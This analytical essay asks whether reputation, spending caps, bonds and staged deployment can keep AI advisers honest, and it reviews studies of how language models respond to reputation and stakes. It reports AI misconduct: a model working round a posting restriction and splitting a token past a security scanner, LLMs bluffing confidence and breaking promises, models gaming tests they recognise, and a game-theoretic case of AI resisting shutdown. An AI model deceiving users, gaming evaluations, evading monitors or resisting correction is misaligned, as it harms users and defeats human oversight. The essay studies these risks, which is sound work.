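This argument does not depend on V or δ. A reputational cap fails if the agent is about to leave, but a system due for replacement next month can be retrained as easily as any other. Someone still has to recognise its errors, though. If one recommendation in twenty is bad and the director detects 8% of the bad ones, she will find the first after 250 recommendations on average. Retraining can then also improve the advice that nobody audits, as long as the audited cases are representative of the rest.

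Retraining can make the adviser's mistake worse if the auditors share it. Experts who prefer fashionable topics will mark down sound recommendations for unfashionable ones, and the system will learn to stop making them. So correction and deterrence both fail for judgments whose faults nobody can see.

Small decisions can also add up to a lot of harm. Over several years, a foundation could cut off funding for a line of research by refusing grants of 15, and no single refusal would look important. The low-stakes setting also excludes any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources, because people would not have time to correct it. An adviser that can only recommend grants probably meets this condition, but one that can withdraw money from the foundation's bank account may not.

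### Who has a relationship to lose?

A human adviser who cheats a client loses the client's fees, but with an AI system, the party that gives the bad advice may not be the one that loses the business.

An *instance* is a single running copy of a system, and it may last no longer than one conversation. It has no later rounds of its own to protect, so its V is zero, like that of an adviser who has decided to retire. The *model*, the trained network that all the copies share, lasts longer, but its developer may replace it within months, and it doesn't collect the fees. Whether it behaves as though it valued future use depends on how its developer trained it. The developer does have fees, a reputation and other customers to lose, and the 190 in the funding example is the developer's.

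The cap therefore gives the developer a reason not to bias the advice or skimp on the tests that would reveal a fault. It does not deter a model from pursuing aims that the developer never intended and doesn't know about. Fear of losing customers helps only indirectly, by giving the developer a reason to look for such aims.

### Many copies at once

Copies of the same model will often make the same choice in the same situation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, compares Claude's responses to policies because many people may send Claude the same message. If a system tends to give bad advice in one kind of case, it may do so wherever that case comes up, before any audit is complete.

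The effect on the cap depends on how much a single exposure puts at risk. The table shows the largest grant for which honesty is still worth more than cheating if all the copies can cheat at once. The director has an 8% chance of detecting each bad recommendation, and one party, such as the developer, decides for all the copies.

| Copies acting at once | All share one relationship worth 190 | Each has its own relationship worth 190 | Each has its own, but one exposure ends them all |
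|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 10.7 each, 107 in total | 15.2 each, 152 in total | 107 each, 1,075 in total |
| 100 | 1.9 each, 190 in total | 15.2 each, 1,520 in total | 190 each, 19,000 in total |

If the foundation pays the developer a flat 10 a round to use as many copies of the AI system as it likes, the copies all share one relationship. If ten copies cheat together, the foundation has a 57% chance of catching at least one, so the developer expects to lose 107. If a hundred cheat, the foundation will almost certainly catch at least one, but the developer still has only 190 to lose. If the director gave each of the hundred copies the limit of 15.2 she worked out for one adviser, the developer could gain 1,520 by cheating on every grant.

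If a hundred foundations each use a copy of the system and none hears what the others find, each copy has its own relationship. The limit for each foundation stays at 15.2, and the total exposure grows in proportion to the number of copies. If the foundations publish their audit results, and all of them leave after one audit finds dishonesty, the developer has 19,000 to lose and a much stronger incentive to be honest.

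This doesn't make it wise to put 19,000 at risk. If the bad advice comes from a fault the developer doesn't know about, the developer's incentives won't prevent it, and all hundred copies may have the same fault. A hundred human advisers would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same week. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure. The director should therefore set one limit on total losses across all the copies she uses, and if other foundations use the same model, they should expect their losses to come at the same time. One advantage of copies is that auditing one also provides evidence about the others.

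### What should a new version inherit?

If a new version inherits all the trust the old one earned, a developer could earn trust with a carefully tested system and then replace it with a cheaper one. If it inherits none, the adviser may never get past probation. For example, a director who wants 30 clean audits before raising a limit has to wait for 300 recommendations. At 50 a month, that takes six months, so if the developer releases a new version every four months, the limit would never be raised.

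The director can avoid this by keeping separate records for the developer and for each version. The developer's record should carry over through new versions and name changes, because that record is what the developer stands to lose. Tomašev and colleagues note that one party can create many apparently unrelated agents to manipulate a reputation system, much as people once used disposable pseudonyms. Evidence about the quality of advice should count only for the version that gave it, because even a small change in training can alter how a system behaves. Anthropic acknowledges that any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and wants people to be able to correct them before they spread.

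A new version of an AI system can get through probation faster than a new human adviser. The director can run it on the 300 old applications, compare its recommendations with the previous version's, and send the experts only the cases where they differ. But if the developer used those applications in training, good results on them mean little, so she should keep some of them secret.

### Can an AI system or its developer post a bond?

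Tomašev and colleagues propose that a person or AI agent who takes on a task should first deposit money in an account that neither side controls. The work is accepted unless the person who delegated it challenges it within a set period, which requires posting a bond of the same size. If an automatic check can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether to return the deposit or declare it forfeited.

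An AI agent could technically post such a bond, since software can control an account. But a bond deters cheating only if losing the money matters to whoever decides whether to cheat. The money will usually belong to the developer or the user, and a system not trained to value money has no reason to protect it. A developer could train a system to avoid losing its deposit, but might do better to train it directly not to cheat.

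Developers are better placed than workers to post bonds. To protect a single grant of 100 when the director detects 8% of bad recommendations, the developer would have to deposit 1,060 on top of the 190 it already stands to lose. Few workers could afford a bond of ten times the stake, but a large company could. For a hundred simultaneous grants of 100, a total bond of about 9,800, or 98 per grant, would be enough if a single exposure forfeited the whole amount, because cheating on all of them would almost certainly be exposed at least once. But a court might not enforce so large a penalty, and a small developer might not have the money.

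The matching bond protects the developer against false accusations, but it also discourages honest ones. If the loser's bond goes to the winner, the director can expect to gain from a challenge only if she thinks she is more likely than not to win. She may be right that the adviser steered her towards a weak application but have little hope of proving it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people will disagree about subjective tasks and that some errors will come to light only after the deadline. In those cases they would lower the agent's reputation score, a penalty that again depends on the value of the agent's future business.

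A bond can be useful even if it deters nobody. If the forfeited money goes to the director, it covers some of her loss whether the cause was a dishonest developer or a fault nobody knew about.

### Limits in current proposals and practice

Reputation scores and bonds work only if someone has something to lose. Most controls that developers already use restrict what a system can do, so they work whatever its aims are.

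The simplest stake cap for an AI agent is a spending limit. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system of graduated authority in which agents with little reputation face mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while well-regarded agents work with little interference. The cap limits losses because the payment system can refuse any larger purchase. The prospect of more freedom is meant to improve the agent's conduct, but it works only if someone values that freedom. The design still needs testing.

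A shopping agent also needs a limit on its total spending, including spending by any agents it hires. If it gives ten of them an allowance of 100 each, another 1,000 is at risk unless those allowances come out of its own. Tomašev and colleagues have a similar rule for permissions, which lets an agent pass on only those a subtask requires. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only while the task lasts and, where appropriate, only after a person approves it.

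#### How Anthropic's users extend trust

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, give it more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary, although some people may only be changing a default setting they never liked.

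This is staged trust, but it seems to depend more on experience than on estimates of what could go wrong. In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks also tend to have larger stakes, a cap would require more human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agents' actions were irreversible, or about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in the sample. Claude itself classified each action separately, so the estimate could miss damage that builds up over several steps.

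In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing step-by-step approval in Claude Code with an automated check for most individual and team users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the check tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the agent automatically loses some of its freedom and has to ask for approval again.

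Anthropic made the change partly because users approved 97% of the agent's requests. In its test with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the check stopped 89% of the same commands. People stopped about 17% early in a session but only 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and real users may be more careful because, unlike the testers, they are working on their own projects. Still, a director who counts human approval towards p, her chance of detecting bad advice, could easily overestimate it.

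By these figures, the fallback moves control from the better reviewer to the worse one. But people may pay more attention after a run of blocked actions. They rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its routine requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

#### How OpenAI withdrew and restored access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company lowered a limit after a breach and later partly restored it. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods. In one test, the company told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, following the benchmark's instructions. In another case, it split an access token in two so that a security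 scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards missed only actions that the company judged minor. It then restored limited access, and in July 2026 it reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

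This response limited losses and corrected the model without relying on the model wanting to stay in use. OpenAI also concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence has a result nobody would have approved. The foundation's director has the same problem if her adviser sends twenty grants of 15 to one laboratory. Each grant is within the limit, but they total 300.

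In August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described further work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Restoring access after one set of problems is therefore weak evidence that a developer has found every problem.

In *staged deployment*, developers release a model to a small group, study the results and then widen access. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, objects in Fortune (2025) that a gradual release may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. Starting small answers this objection only if early mistakes are also small and reversible. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other people had already read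 it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak only helped other researchers, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous.

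## Do AI systems respond to reputation and stakes as the scheme requires?

The research funder's limit of 15 works because the developer wants to keep a customer. The same limit can deter the AI system itself only if the system values being used again, looks ahead, and connects what it does now with how much people will trust it later.

Less is known about the first of these than about the other two. Training might produce something like a wish for continued use without anyone intending it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) cite findings that training models on people's ratings can make them manipulative, deceptive and sycophantic, and argue that an aim such as keeping users engaged can arise without being designed. But most of the experiments below give the model a payoff and tell it to earn as much as it can. They show how a system behaves if it wants future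 rewards, and everything that follows depends on that condition.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

In Arghal and colleagues' model, a user faces one task in each of two rounds. A completed task is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works and nets her 0.50, or pay an AI agent 0.10 to try. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, so delegating nets her an average of 0.75 if the task is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. Only the agent observes the task's difficulty. It reports high or low confidence, and she then decides whether to delegate.

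An honest agent reports the truth, and a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has, or how often its tasks are easy. She has to delegate a task to see whether the agent succeeds at it.

In the second round, a strategic agent has no later round in which its reputation matters, so it may as well claim high confidence. In the first round, suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. She then takes a high report as proof that the task is easy, and since easy tasks fail 15% of the time, she blames any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee, fail, and keep its reputation. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. In the condition g ≤ δpV, her confidence that agents are honest has reduced p to zero.

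A strategic agent's behavior depends on its reputation. If she trusts it enough to forgive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, a bluff earns this round's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent still bluffs on every hard task if it values this round's fee at more than 0.85 times the next. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, just often enough that a failure leaves her undecided about using it again.

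Making the AI more patient still doesn't reduce its bluffing, and only changes how often the user forgives a failure. This is a problem for a stake cap, which relies on patience to make agents honest. The cap was designed for a client who can recognise a betrayal when she finds one, but this user can't tell a bluff from an honest failure.

### How a language model played

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, play the agent for the first round. They told the model that it was strategic and highly able, and that it should maximise its total fees. They also gave it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not come from misjudging its own ability. A formula stood in for the user.

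Across 3,999 valid answers, covering many combinations of reputation and patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never reported low confidence on tasks it had been told it would probably complete. The table compares how often it bluffed on hard tasks with the theory's predictions, for reputations good enough that the user would act on a report of high confidence.

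| Weight on this round's fee | Trust survives a failure: model | Theory | One failure ends trust: model | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
| 45% | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 65% | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

In the top row, the next fee counts nineteen times as much as the current one, and the model still bluffed on more than half of the hard tasks. The exact match at 57% is mostly coincidence, because the theoretical figure averages rates from 14% to 93% for different reputations, while the model's rate barely changed with reputation.

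Before each report, the model had to state the fee it expected in each round if it reported high and if it reported low. When these figures favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time, so it could usually compare them correctly. But the figures were wrong. Where the user's trust would survive a failure, the next fee was certain, yet the model expected only 44% of it. It also put the chance that she would delegate after a high report at 68%, when she was certain to. It therefore underestimated how secure its reputation was and bluffed less than it safely could have.

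Arghal and colleagues emphasise this excess of caution. In their data, the model also made the opposite error, which is more worrying for staged trust. Where one failure would end the user's trust, an honest report on a hard task was worth 0.69 of the next fee and a bluff was worth 0.32. The model's estimates averaged 0.37 and 0.33, so it estimated almost no gain from honesty in the case where honesty did the most to protect its future business.

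The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked the model only for a report, it bluffed on 83% of hard tasks, whether or not the user thought it was honest. When they also asked it to predict what the user would do, it bluffed about 41 percentage points more often with the most trusting users than with the least trusting. So it is unclear whether this model responds to reputation at all, and when it did, more trust made it less honest.

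#### What the bluffing would cost

The researchers then calculated that a user who believed these reports would lose 68% of the gains from delegation, which are the extra earnings she would get by using an honest agent instead of doing everything herself. Under the worst of the other prompts, she would lose 85%.

Even if the user knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, about 71% of the loss would remain, because she still couldn't tell which high reports were true. If four in five of an agent's tasks are hard and it bluffs at the measured rate, about 70% of its high reports are false, and she would do better to ignore them. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would be worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents were able.

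The researchers repeated the test with real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chance of being right. Its average confidence was 82% when it was asked plainly and 86% when it was asked the same questions inside the game, but its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. When it claimed confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. Nobody knows why its accuracy fell. These results come from a single model and a game with only two rounds.

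### Broken promises over ten rounds

A longer game gives agents more chance to learn that lying makes others trust them less. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick play ten rounds of six different games in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. It then saw what the others had done and rated its trust in each of them from 1 to 5. The researchers put these ratings into the agent's instructions for the next round, so it didn't have to remember who had lied.

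How often agents broke their promises depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 15% to 97% of its promises, Claude 0% to 62%, and Llama 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken promises, the agent's private plan already included breaking the promise in more than 90% of cases. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what produces a model's behaviour.

In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but they all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. In groups of Claude agents, every agent broke its word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and between 12% and 28% did in later rounds. This looks like learning from lost trust. In groups of GPT agents, the agents broke their word at least 90% of the time in all ten rounds, and their trust in one another stayed close to the minimum. In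 a game where one agent has to volunteer for a burdensome task, the rate at which GPT agents broke their word rose from 10% to more than a third.

Agents sometimes broke fewer promises without behaving any better. When Claude and GPT agents dined together, about 90% of them at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive meal and ordering it. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but everyone earned the same poor payoff as before. A client who raised an agent's limit because of scores like these would be rewarding it for announcing its selfishness accurately. Llama agents in groups of their own usually broke their promises harmlessly, by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. But a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, compared with 2.62 for the others,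 because it kept acting as if their announcements were sincere.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion paper on single-round games, found that for most of the models it tested, agents broke promises without recognising that they were doing so. An agent that doesn't notice it is breaking its word cannot weigh the damage to its reputation, however much it values the future.

### When the last round is announced

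The theory predicts that deterrence disappears in the last round if both sides know it is the last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested this as part of a study of 25 models and 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each model's prompt included the game's length, which was ten rounds.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Until then its record looked much like a trustworthy partner's, as the patient enemy's does in Sobel's model. The scheme would have worked on this model while later rounds remained and failed in the last one, as the theory predicts.

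Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and about 56% of the time in the last, when people in such games usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Fear of losing future business can't explain cooperation in the last round. The Claude models may be disposed to cooperate for its own sake, or they may simply not apply the reasoning about last rounds to this decision, and Affonso could not tell which. The distinction matters because a real disposition might last, whereas the next version could close a gap in reasoning. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round, so a client would have discovered early that it was uncooperative.

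Smaller models may not look ahead in this way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model contributed more to a shared pot when the game might continue than when its length was fixed. The model therefore took some account of the future, but in nearly every version of the test it still contributed in a final round that the prompt had announced. The paper concludes that models of this size recognise the kind of game they are in but don't reason backwards from its end.

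Keeping the end date secret may help with models that cooperate less as a known end approaches. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the prompts gave no hint of how long the game would last, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through all fifteen rounds. That experiment differed from Affonso's in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Affonso also found that cooperation changed greatly between model versions. Among OpenAI's smallest models, it fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. These changes support giving each new version its own record.

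### When the stakes are larger

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with all payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling doesn't change the gain from cheating relative to the value of future play, so a player who cared only about the payoffs would behave the same way at every scale. For the same reason, shrinking every stake equally does nothing to deter cheating by an adviser who charges a percentage.

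The models' cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the payoffs, often in opposite directions for different models. The researchers also told each agent either that it was selfish or that it was cooperative. When no payoff in the prompt was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if they had been told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if they had been told they were cooperative.

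The size of a number in the prompt seems to affect these models in ways unrelated to incentives. A funder whose AI adviser behaved well on grants of 15 could not assume it would behave well on grants of 100, even if she had raised the value of the relationship in proportion.

Han and colleagues scaled every round together, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when one decision is much larger than those that follow. The Confidence Game comes closer because it varied the weight of the current fee relative to the next. As that ratio rose 35-fold, from one nineteenth to nearly two, the model's bluffing across all reputations rose only from about 50% to 65%. A cap assumes that the agent is honest below some threshold and dishonest above it, but this model was not reliably honest at any ratio.

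More time to think may help a little. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving up more and more, and asked what they would recommend. The models tended to be more honest when they reasoned first, and more so when they reasoned for longer. In the Confidence Game, too, the model bluffed on 56% of hard tasks when it first had to work out its expected payoffs, compared with 83% when it only had to report. But the prompt that asked for payoffs also included more detail about the second round, which may account for some of the difference.

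### AI systems as auditors

The scheme also needs someone to check the work, and a foundation short of experts might use other AI systems. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how six models decide when to stop checking a partner. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password, and each knew one part. Three were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. An agent could pay one of its four coins to check someone else's part, or submit a password for the whole group. A correct password freed everyone still alive, while a wrong one killed the agent that submitted it. If nobody submitted one, the game eliminated an agent at random.

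Chen compared how much each model checked when it had memories of earlier games with a reliable partner and when it had no memories. In other sessions, the partner made mistakes in some of the games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable partner | Change | Survival when the partner sometimes failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 74% |
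| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 44% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show that never trusting anyone can do harm. It kept checking a partner that had never been wrong. It seldom submitted a password, and it survived about half as often as GPT-5.1. Of its agents' deaths, 99% happened because nobody had submitted a password and 1% because of a wrong one. This game punishes delay severely, so the harm would be smaller where delay matters less. But a foundation would be making the same mistake if it re-examined every recommendation until the deadline had passed.

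The four models that learned to trust would save a foundation money, but they would also weaken deterrence. Suppose an auditor begins by checking 60% of an adviser's judgments and always recognises a false one. In the running example, the cap is 0.6 × 190 = 114. If the auditor reduces its checks by 85% after a run of good results, as GPT-5.1 did, it checks only 9% of judgments and the cap falls to 17. An adviser who wanted to steal 100 could simply wait for the checks to fall. The client should therefore set a fixed audit rate herself rather than leave it to the auditor.

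The timing of failures mattered more than their number. When the partner failed in two consecutive games at the start, Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner's part of the password. When the two failures came four games apart, it aimed only 24% there, about what it would have done anyway. Claude Opus showed a smaller difference in the same direction. An auditor that behaved this way would check a system that had broken down briefly and been repaired more closely than one that spaced out its betrayals. Chen ran each of these conditions only ten times, with simple arithmetic puzzles, so the figures are rough. The experiment also measures how models trust others, which may have little to do with how carefully they protect their own reputations.

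### Playing a part or acting from training

In the Confidence Game, the prompt instructed the model to be strategic, and Shi and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own outcome. A model that follows such instructions may just be playing the role it was given. The results are still good evidence of what could happen if a developer or user gives a system these aims, but weaker evidence of what the system would do without them.

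*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares agents instructed to deceive a customer with agents that had only a reason to. Among eleven models that lied often enough to study closely, agents lied about 91% of the time with instructions and about 38% without them, so instructions account for much of the lying but far from all of it.

The experiment also varied how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. Both rates stayed almost the same at all three levels of trust, even though customers who began with more trust lost more of it by the end. An agent guarding its reputation should have lied less when it had more trust to lose.

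Researchers can also train a disposition into a model instead of describing one in the prompt. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an experiment with models trained to be either prosocial or antisocial. Each had $10 and chose how much to send to another player, who could send some back. After ten exchanges in which the other player had been fair, the prosocial models sent about $8.60 however that player was described. The antisocial models sent $7.30 to someone described only as a person but $3.70 to someone described as the user of an AI assistant. The game did not test how models repay trust. If a similar difference appears there, a client could learn little from how a system had treated other people.

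### When a model recognises a test

Training can also teach a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied this by making some versions of a model believe that the grader rewarded honesty and others believe that it rewarded finishing the task. Early in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, these beliefs made little difference to how often the model broke its promises. Later in training, the model broke its promises only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

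Such a model would do well in any test that it recognised as a test of honesty. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*, and it threatens staged trust because the client uses test results to decide when to raise the limit. Suppose a system gives bad advice in one in five of the cases it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, its chance of passing fifty in a row is about 1 in 70,000. If it recognises nine in ten, the chance is 36%. If it passes all fifty, the client sees the same clean record as from an honest system. This is pooling again, but the system only has to notice when it is being tested, rather than plan years ahead.

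Random audits of live decisions are less vulnerable, because the client can choose what to audit after the system has given its advice, so nothing in the case itself reveals that anyone will check it. But she can audit only the kinds of decisions she has already delegated, and audits of small grants won't show how the system would handle a large one. To learn that, she still needs tests that the system can't recognise.

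A system that puts great weight on its test results could also do harm during a test. Suppose an agent taking a cybersecurity test breaks into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored. A better test result has no market price, so anyone who set the agent's limits by how much money it could gain would have counted this incentive as zero.

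## What can be done when one decision is worth more than the whole relationship?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model, Mythos, but judged it too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites Mythos as a sign of what AI systems will soon be able to do. A company deciding whether to release such a model might ask an AI adviser if it is safe, but the company can't start with a lower-stakes version of the question.

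Suppose the adviser's developer has a share in the launch and would gain 10,000 if the adviser gave a false assurance. The company's future business is worth 190 to the developer. Even if every false assurance were discovered, that gain would be more than fifty times the cap. To raise the cap to 10,000 through the quality premium, the company would have to pay a premium of about 526 a round instead of 10.

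### Splitting the decision

Breaking the question into ten parts, such as whether the model can help someone build a weapon or copy itself to outside computers, may not make each answer a small decision. The model is safe only if it is safe on all ten, so one lie among nine true answers is enough for the company to release a dangerous model. The temptation to lie on any one part can therefore be the full 10,000.

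Small distortions can also add up. Suppose each of ten independent dangers has a 3% chance of causing serious harm, and the adviser reports 1% for each. An auditor could easily attribute any one of these differences to honest disagreement. Together, the reports imply a 10% chance of harm when the true chance is 26%. A company that accepts risks of up to 15% would then release the model, although no single answer looked decisive.

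Staged deployment doesn't solve the problem either if one early customer can use the model to do irreparable damage, or if someone steals a copy.

### Waiting, or keeping the power to undo it

Delay is useful if the company will learn something in the meantime. If a better safety test will be ready in ten rounds and the company's own discount factor is 0.95 per round, waiting reduces the launch's value to the company by about 40%. Delay alone doesn't make the adviser more trustworthy, because the same 10,000 will still be at stake in ten rounds.

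Being able to reverse the decision does more. Suppose the company can withdraw the model as soon as it discovers a false assurance, and the developer then loses its gain as well as the relationship. The developer gains g only if nobody discovers the lie, so honesty is worthwhile when

(1 − p)g ≤ δpV

| Chance of discovery | Largest temptation resisted if the developer keeps its gain | Largest temptation resisted if discovery also removes the gain |
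|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 190 |
| 90% | 171 | 1,710 |
| 99% | 188 | 18,810 |

A temptation of 10,000 requires a discovery rate of about 98%, which would be hard for any safety test to achieve. The company must also act before the developer has spent the money or the model has done its damage. It can switch off its own servers, but a criminal will still know what the model taught him.

### Asking several advisers

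Suppose each of three advisers would wrongly approve an unsafe model 10% of the time, and the company releases a model only if all three approve. If their errors are independent, all three will approve about one unsafe model in a thousand. If they are copies of one system and always make the same errors, they will approve one in ten. If half of each adviser's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same flawed research, the rate is about 5%, and a fourth adviser would hardly lower it.

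The advisers' interests have to be independent too. Salib and Goldstein argue that if copies of an AI have identical goals and can coordinate, they are best described as a single decision-maker. Three advisers from unrelated developers are harder to corrupt. If each developer has 190 to lose, someone who wanted a false approval would have to pay at least 570 in bribes. But someone who stood to gain 10,000 would still profit from paying that, and it would take 53 such advisers for the bribes to exceed the gain.

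A panel of 53 would be useless, however. If each adviser wrongly rejects a safe model 10% of the time, three independent advisers block 27% of safe models and 53 block nearly all of them. A competitor who wanted to stop the launch would also need to bribe only one adviser. So a few independent advisers protect well against mistakes, but less well against a very large temptation.

### Leaving the decision to people

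The company can let the AI system gather evidence and have people decide. This prevents the system from acting on its own, but people who can't evaluate the evidence will mostly approve whatever it recommends. They need a way to test the main claims themselves and enough time to do it.

The people deciding may also have the wrong incentives. Salib and Goldstein point out that when a company shuts down an AI that might fight back, the company gets the benefit while most of the risk falls on everyone else. Launches are similar. An executive whose shares will double in value after a launch is tempted to approve it, and her salary may not be enough to outweigh that temptation. Keeping the decision with people is therefore safest when they would also suffer if they were wrong, or when they gain nothing from either answer.

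### Giving an AI system more to lose

So far, the developer has been the party with something to lose. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask how an AI system itself could have enough to lose. They consider the temptation to overthrow human control, which is even larger than the temptation to falsify a safety report.

The argument concerns future AI systems that can plan as well as people do and have goals that partly conflict with ours. These systems are powerful enough that they might win a conflict with us, but not so powerful that they could ignore the losses from fighting it. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to shut it down or retrain it if its goals are wrong, and the system has good reason to prevent this.

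Salib and Goldstein model the result as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and an AI attack includes anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

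Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could reasonably model the situation as a different game.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose (its V in the cap is zero).

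A legal right not to be deleted would give the AI something, but only at people's expense. In one version of the model, people make the AI work for them and leave it 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. They keep 3,500, so both sides accept the arrangement. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is less to share. People would have to leave the AI at least 1,000, so they would keep at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if they left it alone, it would attack. Such a right is also hard to believe in, since people could always gain by revoking it.

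#### How small trades could outweigh an attack

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes.

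In one model, each trade earns both sides 3. Either side can attack at any time, which ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side would have earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

This calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein think would generally only increase the number of trades required. But at a discount factor of 0.95 per trade, even an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 60 today. The series can match 5,000 only if each trade is worth 250 or the discount factor is at least 0.9994. Frequent trading can overcome this problem. If the discount factor is 0.95 per year and trades happen daily, the series is worth about 21,000.

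The model also makes past trade look more protective than it is. An attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if attacking wiped out everything it had already earned. In the article's three-round example, cooperating throughout earns 12 and attacking earns 10. But if an attacker kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Only the trade it still expects can restrain it, as with any other stake cap. Trade also makes both sides richer, so there may be more to seize later.

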